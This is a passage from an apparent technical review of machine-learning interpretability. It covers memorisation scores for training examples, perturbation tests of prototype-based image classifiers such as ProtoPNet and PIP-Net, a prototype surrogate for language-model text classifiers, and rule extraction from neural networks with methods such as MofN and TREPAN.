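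Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed images. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 easiest images barely changed accuracy on unperturbed test images, from 87.19% to 87.27%. Removing hard images improved test accuracy, more so in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues prove for a simple linear classifier that perturbations increase difficulty more for examples near the decision boundary than for those far from it. They conclude that adversarially trained networks can fit hard images only by memorising their labels.

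### Why memorising rare cases can help

Traditionally, researchers have regarded such memorisation as a fault. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that high accuracy can depend on it, and defined the memorisation score of a training example x as

mem(x) = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x),

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training.

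Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts that an applicant will repay if the most similar applicant in the records did. It classifies everyone in the records correctly, since each person's nearest record is their own. If B's record is removed, B's nearest record is A, who also repaid, so B scores 1 − 1 = 0. D, E and I each score 1 − 0 = 1, because the classifier gets each of them wrong when their own record is removed.

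A prototype chosen by its features can be badly represented once labels are taken into account. Example I was one of the three prototypes, but its nearest neighbour, E, has the opposite label.

Feldman models a dataset as a mixture of many small groups, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. The learner cannot reliably predict a group's label until it has seen an example from the group. If group sizes have a long tail, meaning that rare groups together make up a substantial share of all cases, many groups will appear exactly once among n training examples. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again. Others make up about 1/n of all cases, so it pays to remember their label. A single example does not show which kind of group it comes from, so the learner has to memorise both kinds. In Feldman's theorem,

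expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong.

Here τ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

The expectations are taken over the possible frequencies α of a group. The probability of seeing a group exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is an average of α weighted by that probability.

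Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is at least about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that guessed the labels of these examples among ten classes would get 90% of them wrong. Its error would be about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%.

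The argument assumes that a learner can infer little about a new group's label from other groups. It does not justify memorising every mislabelled example. If such an example belongs to a well-populated group, the learner can infer the correct label from the other members, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

### Measuring memorisation

Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Each network trained on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the networks had therefore trained on any given image and the rest had not, so the same networks could be used to score every image.

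About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by about 2.6. So the memorised images were somewhat more useful than average, even though they included outliers and label errors.

Feldman and Zhang also measured influence, which is the same difference calculated for a test image instead of for x itself. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which were paired with only one training image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs. When they removed the training images in these CIFAR-100 pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.14% to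 45.38%. The paired test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the memorised images helped almost only with test images that resembled them, as the theory predicts.

Some of this benefit is an artefact of how the datasets were put together. Influences above 0.4 nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

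The memorisation score measures whether a network still predicts an example's label when that example is left out of training. Holdout retraining starts with a network that has already learned the example, replaces all the training data at once, and measures any change in the predicted probabilities, even if the predicted class stays the same. It needs one extra round of training instead of thousands, but a large change could mean either that the example has little support or that the decision boundary is nearby. Feldman and Zhang note that their memorisation score also finds atypical images but is not directly related to the five earlier scores.

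Guo and colleagues judged holdout retraining ineffective for finding prototypes and blamed the randomness of training. However, they describe comparing the features of several models trained on the same dataset, rather than those of one network before and after further training. Their procedure is closer to the version that Carlini and colleagues had already rejected as unstable.

Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut in which they kept a fully trained network's latent space and retrained only its last layer. They found 38 memorised CIFAR-100 images this way, compared with 18,099 through full retraining. The trained network had already placed memorised images close to others of their class. A prototype selected in a network's latent space may therefore look typical there only because the network memorised it.

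Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, suppressed memorisation during training instead of removing images. They gave each training image an arbitrary extra label and added an output layer to predict it. The layer can succeed only if the network's internal numbers identify individual images. On ImageNet, it eventually predicted about 70% of the labels correctly. The researchers then penalised the rest of the network for making the labels predictable.

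The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. It did not help on small subsets of ImageNet, and in a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the network could no longer recognise the rare classes. When the researchers added wrong labels, the penalty helped considerably. These results suggest that memorisation helps where data are sparse and hurts where they are plentiful or mislabelled. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues gained from removing hard examples from CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100.

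### Scores for language models

For language models, researchers call the same idea counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines it as a model's average accuracy on a text when the training subset contains the text, minus its average accuracy when the subset does not. The main obstacle is the compute that retraining requires. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests avoiding retraining by comparing the model's loss on a training string with its loss on unseen strings of similar frequency.

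*TRAP* (2026) uses only two models, each trained on one half of the data. The difference between their predictions gives an estimate that is right on average, but the estimate from a single pair is noisy because it depends on the split and on the randomness of training.

Near-duplicates can make memorisation scores misleading, and more retraining would not fix this. If the training data contain several versions of a text, a model can predict one version from the others, so that version's memorisation score is low. Yet *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that such texts were on average five times more extractable from the model. A low score therefore shows that other training examples support the text, but those examples may be near-copies of it. The paper proposes examining how every training example affects the prediction, which makes near-duplicates stand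 out. This also worked for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) scores pairs of responses, one of which people prefer, by how many training steps a language model needs to learn them. The models learned the pairs in a consistent order over ten runs with different training data and with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues had rejected a similar score for images because the order changed with the network's architecture. Whether learning order is mainly a property of the data seems to depend on the task and the models.

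### Density, difficulty, label error or closeness to the boundary

An image can score badly because few others resemble it, its class is difficult, its label is wrong or it lies near the decision boundary. These properties often occur together, which is probably why the five scores correlate, but they can also occur separately. In MNIST, for example, networks classify the digit "1" very confidently, but a small change is enough to switch the output to another digit.

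An experimenter can separate the properties by changing one while holding another fixed. Suppose the lender adds a record of someone with an income of 53 and a debt of 16 who did not repay. Under the nearest-neighbour classifier, record I's memorisation score falls from 1 to 0 because it now has a close neighbour with the same outcome. Its distance to the boundary remains 2.5, half the distance to E. Here the memorisation score, unlike boundary distance, reflects support from similar records.

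In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) ran comparable experiments on neural networks. They trained a network on half of a dataset and then on the other half, and recorded when the network learned and when it forgot each example from the first half.

| Planted property | Learning time | Forgetting time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on 10% of CIFAR-10 | overlaps heavily with that of correct labels | much shorter |
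| Harder images (CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with MNIST digits) | longer | little difference |
| Rarer groups (subclasses of 500 down to 32 images) | longer | little difference |

Learning time therefore reflected difficulty and rarity, while forgetting time mostly reflected label errors. Forgetting time ranked a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 90% for scores from the first round of training. Holdout retraining is closely related to this method, so a large retraining score may also indicate a wrong label more often than a rare group. But quick forgetting does not prove that a label is wrong. In a task with only horses and aeroplanes, the network quickly forgot correctly labelled horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds because it had relied on the background.

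The kind of example that scores highly can also change during training. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) scores each image by how much its predicted probabilities differ between ordinary gradient descent and a variant that favours solutions robust to small changes in the network's weights. Midway through training, high-scoring images clustered near the boundaries between classes in latent space, but late in training they were mostly outliers with little effect on accuracy on other images. Using the score to choose which images to label improved accuracy by up to 3% over earlier methods.

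Difficulty also depends on the model and the dataset. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) defines it as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is a random forest's predicted probability for one of two classes. A prediction of 0.5 gives a difficulty of 1, and 0.9 gives 0.2. The study then trained a different kind of model on the data. It cautions that an example near the forest's boundary may not be near that model's boundary.

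*Diversity Without Labels* (2026) compared standard difficulty scores with a feature calculated without labels. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the 10% of images with the highest values of this feature were 0.63 standard deviations harder than average. On PascalVOC, another image dataset, the images with the lowest values were harder, by up to 0.80 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was weak or absent. The same feature therefore may not identify difficult examples in a new dataset.

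Useful rare cases and label errors are especially hard to tell apart, because both have high memorisation scores. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, distinguishes them by their influence on other examples. A useful rare case improves the prediction for at least one test example, while an error does not. For a new applicant with an income of 47 and a debt of 11, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicts repayment if E is in the records and default if E is not. If the applicant repays, E's record was useful. This check works only if the test data include someone like E, and rare groups are the most likely to be missing from that data.

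## Perturbation tests of networks that classify by prototypes

When developers build prototypes into a network, its explanations consist of comparisons the network actually made. To find out how much people can learn from these comparisons, researchers change an image in a way that people barely notice, or alter one property such as colour, and record how the comparisons change.

### How ProtoPNet scores an image

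ProtoPNet made this approach popular. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. A standard image network first turns a 224 × 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors in latent space. Each of the 49 vectors roughly corresponds to one patch of the photograph. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total, each a vector of the same length as a patch vector.

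For every prototype p and patch vector z, the network calculates

similarity(z, p) = ln((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)),

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for identical vectors, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the photograph.

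A final layer scores each species with a weighted sum of the prototype similarities. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head, corresponding to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Early in training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With only these two prototypes, the scores would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for Brewer's sparrow.

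### How training ties prototypes to real photographs

At first the prototypes are just adjustable numbers. Training moves them and the patch vectors together to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is the average, over all training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of the image's species. Lowering it brings at least one patch of each image close to one of those prototypes. The separation cost is minus the same average for prototypes of other species, so lowering it pushes patches away from those. If the two heads above were the nearest prototypes from the sparrow's own species and from other species, the sparrow photograph would contribute 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost.

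ProtoPNet then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same species. This step, called projection, lets the network display each prototype as a patch of a real training image. An earlier network by some of the same researchers needed a separate decoder to draw its prototypes, and the decoder could not produce realistic pictures from natural photographs.

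Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the movements are small enough and the correct species leads the runner-up by at least

2m ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is always above 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. For comparison, the two best-matching parts that the researchers show for a red-bellied woodpecker had similarities of 6.5 and 4.4. The theorem therefore protects only predictions with a comfortable lead.

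Finally, training adjusts the last layer's weights while the prototypes stay fixed. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so the network scores a species mostly by the parts it finds rather than by the absence of other species' parts.

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same base and trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird:

| Base network | ProtoPNet's accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy |
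|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and on the two oldest base networks it raised accuracy. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best bird classifiers of the time, but a person would then have three times as many prototypes to look at.

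### What the design guarantees

The claim that a prototype network uses its prototypes in its computation is easily confused with the claim that a person can tell what those prototypes mean.

ProtoPNet computes each class score as a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes, so the prototypes are guaranteed to be part of the computation, and changing a prototype's numbers would generally change the scores. An analyst can also find prototypes after training by searching for images that strongly activate some part of a network, but these are not guaranteed to be part of the computation.

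A person may not be able to interpret a prototype from its picture, because a picture of a bird's head does not show which of its properties the prototype's vector records. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a prototype network can still identify bird species with 85% accuracy when its prototypes come from photographs of cars. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes represent what their pictures appear to show.

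### Similar to the network, similar to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if the network gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when the patches look similar to people. Researchers can test this condition. It fails if the network gives a high score to patches that look different to people, or a low score to patches that look similar to them.

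In one test, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see to an image of a bird. The network still classified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. They concede that this is not very surprising, since carefully crafted noise can mislead almost any image network.

Their test of the other direction needs no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves marks that people hardly notice. Such a difference in compression could arise by accident if a hospital or a museum collected its images from two sources. They then trained three ProtoPNets, based on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. For test photographs from the compressed species, they found the most similar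 prototype and checked how the similarity changed when they gave the network the uncompressed original.

In the examples shown, similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply after compression, although the original and compressed images look alike to a person. It dropped more for some prototypes than for others, and the prototypes that ranked highest for the compressed image were often not the ones that ranked highest for the original. The network therefore gave different explanations for the two images.

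Accuracy fell as well:

| Base network | Test images compressed like the training images | Original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from about half of the images. Accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, which narrow the choice from 200 species to 100.

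Any image network might have learned the same shortcut, but the prototypes failed to reveal it, even though the network relied on it heavily. A person who checked the explanation saw one bird's head matched with another and had no reason to suspect that file format mattered. The lender's district rule failed differently, by naming a feature that the model did not use.

The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice, because Hoffmann and colleagues created a perfect link between compression and half the species. They describe their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry most about medical imaging, where people are worse at noticing that a match makes no sense.

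### Training against known disturbances

To break the link between compression and species, Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the three networks, compressing each training image with a probability of 50% regardless of its species. The difference in accuracy between the two test sets shrank to less than two points. The similarities also became much steadier, though they still changed somewhat.

How much accuracy the retrained networks lost depends on the comparison. They reached about 75% to 77% on the compressed test set, down from 80% to 82% before retraining, but the shortcut had raised the earlier figures. On original photographs, they scored 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3%, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for networks trained without any compression, a loss of at most about two points.

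Protecting against crafted noise reduced accuracy far more. With standard training, Hoffmann and colleagues could use such noise to move at least one of the five strongest prototypes to a wrong place in 99.5% of test images for ResNet-18 and 93% for ResNet-34. Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

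Both remedies work only against disturbances that the developers thought of. For example, a team that had not considered compression would not have randomly compressed its training images.

### PIP-Net

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) made consistency part of prototype training because a single prototype in earlier networks could refer to several different things in the real world.

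PIP-Net treats each number in a patch vector as the presence of one prototype, instead of using separate prototype vectors. It rescales the numbers to add up to 1, which encourages each patch to belong to a single prototype. During training, the network receives two versions of the same photograph that differ, for example, in brightness or colour. An alignment loss of −ln(z′ · z″) compares each patch's vectors z′ and z″ from the two versions. With only two prototypes, a patch that scores (0.9, 0.1) in both versions has a loss of −ln 0.82 = 0.20. If the second version scores (0.1, 0.9), the loss rises to −ln 0.18 = 1.71. The network therefore learns to assign a patch to the same prototype when the brightness or colour changes.

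With the alignment loss alone, the network could assign every patch to the same prototype. PIP-Net prevents this with a second loss that rewards using every prototype somewhere in each batch of images. The weights in the last layer are all positive or zero, so a prototype can never lower a class's score. Each class score is the sum of contributions from a few prototypes.

The extra losses make training more complicated. *OPAL* (2026), a later single-stage design, notes that PIP-Net uses two training stages and two auxiliary losses, and that another successor, LucidPPN, depends on a separate model to find object parts. Alignment also doesn't guarantee that a prototype has one meaning. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), PIP-Net's prototypes often still combine distinct things, such as throats and heads of different colours. Two versions of one photograph always show the same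 bird, so the alignment loss never penalises a prototype for also responding to a different part of another bird.

### Describing what a prototype responds to

Researchers can also add a description to each picture, without changing the network. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues proposed this in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), a year before the compression experiment. They alter a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time. For example, they smooth away fine detail to change the texture and warp the image along a wave to change the shape. They then measure how far the similarity to a prototype falls at the same place in the photograph, and a large fall means that the characteristic mattered.

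To describe a prototype in general, they average these falls in similarity over all training images, weighting each image by its original similarity. Suppose that altering the hue reduces a prototype's similarity from 5 to 3 in one image and from 4 to 3 in another, and leaves it at 0.1 in a third image that lacks the part. The plain average of the falls is 1.0, but the weighted average is (2 × 5 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 0.1) / 9.1 ≈ 1.5, because the image without the part has very little weight.

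The descriptions corrected some natural misreadings of the prototypes. Hue mattered most for a prototype showing red webbed feet, which a person might assume stands for the webbing. The photographs of other species that matched it best showed red feet without webs. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but its hue mattered little, and the best matches had dark and light stripes around a dark eye.

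Agreement with the best-matching photographs is the main support for the method, because nobody has a list of what each prototype responds to. Nauta and colleagues also report a statistical check that the descriptions are the same for training and test images. This check is hard to interpret because they cite very small p-values as evidence of no difference, while small p-values normally indicate a difference. They also acknowledge that the image changes can overlap, since smoothing away texture may blur a shape.

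The method could have exposed the compression marks only if someone had added compression to the list of characteristics, because it helps a person choose among explanations they have already thought of.

### Measures of prototype quality

Most of the evidence so far consists of striking examples. To compare whole networks, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a variant in which several species can share a prototype. All three used the same base network, ResNet-50. On the bird photographs, the results included:

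| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active on an average image | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

A prototype counts as active here if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest one for that image. Most active prototypes have practically no effect on a given species' score, because over 99% of ProtoPNet's final weights are practically zero. About 14 prototypes per species still have an effect, and some of their weights are negative. An explanation that shows only the few strongest matches can therefore describe each one accurately but omit part of the calculation.

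To test stability, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added noise, a light blur and mild JPEG compression, all at once. PIP-Net's prototypes kept their positions and strengths best, as its training would suggest. The final class scores sometimes shifted more than the prototypes did, although the predicted class remained fairly stable. The compression was much weaker than in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment (90% quality instead of 20%) and did not differ between groups of species, so good results on this test do not rule out a similar shortcut.

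Another perturbation test checks whether the highlighted area contains everything relevant to a match. ProtoPNet originally marked a match by enlarging its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, which assumes that each vector depends only on the patch beneath it. Schlinge and colleagues used a more elaborate method that traces a similarity back to individual pixels. They then added noise everywhere outside the highlighted box, which should have left the similarity unchanged if the box was complete. The highlighting worked best for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes also depended on areas outside the box, so the statement "this part of the image matched" can be partly wrong.

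Schlinge and colleagues used the body parts marked in the bird photographs to count which parts each prototype highlighted across the test set. The least encouraging result is that prototypes in all three networks tended to highlight several different parts, though PIP-Net did slightly better than the others. A person can often guess what a prototype stands for from one photograph, but the guess may be wrong for the next.

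These networks were up to ten points less accurate than in the original papers. PIP-Net also had a grid of 7 × 7 patches instead of its usual 28 × 28, and a finer grid might separate body parts better. PIP-Net's developers had reported purer prototypes, but they measured purity only on the ten training images that matched each prototype best, where its meaning is likely to be clearest.

Prototypes can also repeat each other. In Nauta and colleagues' ProtoPNet, 63 pairs of prototypes within the same species were identical and another 93 pairs were nearly identical. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues) describes the same tendency in this family of networks more generally. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) reports that six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for one species were on almost the same wing pattern, and that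 five of its prototypes for another species were on the background.

Lin and Wright propose two measures based on the marked body parts. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that land on at least one part (precision) with the share of parts that at least one prototype lands on (recall):

coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose five of ten prototypes are on the background and the other five are on the wing, one of 15 parts. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/15 and coverage is only 0.12. Diversity is 1 minus the average of how much prototypes on the same part overlap and how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts.

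Their own network, DAPL, splits the patch vectors among ten attention heads, parallel components that each combine information from across the image differently. Each head has one prototype per species, so each species' ten prototypes have different inputs. An optional loss term discourages matches on the background.

| Network | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
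| ProtoPShare (merges similar prototypes) | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet (limits the area behind each match) | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with background loss | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

More varied prototypes therefore need not reduce accuracy. A network that must use ten different places in an image may even become more accurate because it has more evidence. The background also helps accuracy. Lin and Wright got their best accuracy, 82.0%, when they let the prototypes use a moderate amount of it. Similarly, when Schlinge and colleagues removed about 108 supposed background prototypes from ProtoPNet, accuracy fell by a percentage point.

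Coverage and diversity measure where a prototype matches, but not which features it responds to there. A prototype that responded to compression artifacts on the wing would still count as a good wing prototype. Distinguishing it from one that responds to the wing itself requires a test that changes the artifacts but not the wing.

Such tests are rare even in medicine. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging and analysed 101 of them in detail. Only 26 of the 101 offered explicit explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. Many of the other 75 used prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from few labelled scans.

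### A prototype surrogate for language models

ProtoSurE uses prototypes to explain a different model, whereas all of these networks classify with their own prototypes. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) designed it in *Learning to Explain* as a surrogate for language models that classify texts. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*.

ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and turns each sentence into a vector. It compares each vector with 10 to 100 prototypes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight, and the surrogate adds up the results over all sentences. In Wei and colleagues' hotel review example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. The prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence contributes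 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87. Sentences about helpful staff and about breakfast contribute 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

The prototypes begin as the centres of clusters of training sentences. Training then adjusts them so that the surrogate reproduces the language model's outputs, with small penalties for prototypes that match no sentence or overlap with others. Wei and colleagues collected 2,000 outputs for each combination of model and dataset. Fidelity was as follows:

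| Language model | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | Encyclopedia topics | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

Average fidelity is 89.6%. The models are small and now old, and the tasks have only two or four classes. Fidelity was highest for hotel reviews, where a single sentence usually reveals the verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B, just 128 hotel reviews were enough to reach 95.0%.

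In ProtoSurE, the claim that prototypes enter the computation is true only of the surrogate. The fidelity scores are not evidence that the language models compare sentences with typical examples. To bring the surrogate closer to the language model, ProtoSurE also uses estimates of which words influenced the model, which can be calculated only with access to its internals. Without these estimates, average fidelity fell by less than one point, so the surrogate can evidently match the outputs almost as often with no information about which words the language model relied on.

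Wei and colleagues therefore also removed sentences and reran the language models. Deleting the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important changed the output in 18.7% of cases on average, compared with 15.8% for integrated gradients, the best of four standard methods on this test. A low rate can be acceptable, because a review with five compliments stays positive without one of them. But the rank correlation between a sentence's importance and the effect of deleting it was only 0.105, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.095 for the best competing method. ProtoSurE's ranking was therefore a poor guide to which single sentence affected the language model's output.

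ProtoSurE's prototypes are also hard to interpret in the same way as ProtoPNet's. ProtoSurE displays the training sentence nearest to each prototype but does not project the prototype onto that sentence, so the two can differ. The breakfast sentence in the hotel review complains about "a few cold pastries" and praises the coffee, but it still counts as positive because it resembles a prototype about breakfast. A person would have to rewrite the sentence, for instance by removing the praise, to learn whether that prototype responds to a good breakfast or to any mention of breakfast.

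## Extracting rules that describe a whole model

ProtoSurE imitates a model with prototypes. Researchers have been imitating neural networks with if-then rules for much longer. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject and dates the first method to 1988.

There are two main ways to extract rules from a neural network. Decompositional methods derive rules from each unit inside the network and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as an oracle, querying it and learning rules from its outputs. Some hybrid methods combine elements of both.

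### Reading a rule off a single neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and, in the simplest case, switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In an example from Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, three of the inputs have a weight of 2.5 each and the threshold is 4.5. Each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). If these are the neuron's only inputs, its output depends just on how many of them are on:

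| Inputs that are on | Total | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | off |
| one | 2.5 | off |
| two | 5.0 | on |
| three | 7.5 | on |

The neuron therefore follows the rule "if at least two of the three inputs are on, switch on". This is an m-of-n rule, which requires at least m of n conditions to hold. Writing it as ordinary rules would take three statements, one for each pair of inputs. Writing "at least five of ten" that way would take 252.

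Trained weights are rarely equal. With weights of 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7, the rule still holds exactly, because the two smallest add up to 4.8, which is above the threshold, and the largest alone is below it. But with weights of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the two smallest add up to only 4.0, which is below the threshold, so the rule is wrong for one of the eight possible inputs. The MofN algorithm, which Towell and Shavlik published in 1993, accepts some errors of this kind. It groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, drops groups that make no difference, retrains the thresholds and writes down the rules.

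Other decompositional methods search for ordinary rules, which can take a very long time. Each input can appear in a rule as "on", appear as "off" or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. For a single neuron, the sign of an input's weight shows whether "on" or "off" helps activate the neuron, so the search only needs to consider that state or leave the input out. This reduces the number of rules to 2ⁿ, or about a million for 20 inputs.

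To describe a whole network, an analyst extracts rules for every hidden unit (a neuron between the inputs and the output) and substitutes them into the rules for the output. Suppose the output turns on if either of two hidden units, A and B, is on. If A turns on when inputs 1 and 2 are both on, and B turns on when input 5 is on, the combined rule is "the output turns on if inputs 1 and 2 are both on, or if input 5 is on".

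This works only if the hidden units behave like on/off switches. Craven points out that they often take intermediate values that matter for the output. A larger network also tends to produce a longer set of rules, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

### TREPAN: learning from the network's outputs

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm that builds a decision tree. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it can also extract trees from other kinds of classifier.

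TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree from the top, searching at each node for a condition that separates the outputs well. One measure of separation is information gain, the amount by which a split reduces the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the share of examples with a given output.

This step can select a feature that the model does not use. A tree learner that had only the lender's ten outputs would start with district, which is not in the lender's formula. With four approvals among ten applicants, the entropy is 0.97. Splitting by district gives three northern applicants with an entropy of 0 and seven southern ones with an entropy of 0.59. The weighted average is 0.41, so the gain is 0.56. The best condition on debt or income, "debt below 9.5", has a gain of only 0.42.

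TREPAN reduces this risk by drawing extra inputs at nodes that few training examples reach. In the original experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. If 600 training examples reached a node, it drew 400 more and ran the network on them. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, while ensuring that the input meets every condition on the path to the node. For the lender, most of the 1,000 inputs would then combine districts with incomes and debts at random, so district would be almost useless for predicting the formula's output.

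Each split can be an m-of-n condition. TREPAN starts with the best single condition, then tries adding others and keeps changes that separate the network's outputs better. For example, it might change "debt below 9.5" to "debt below 9.5 or income above 60" (1-of-2), or to "debt below 9.5 and income above 60" (2-of-2).

Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands the node where the tree has the most fidelity to gain, which is the node with the largest value of

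share of inputs that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

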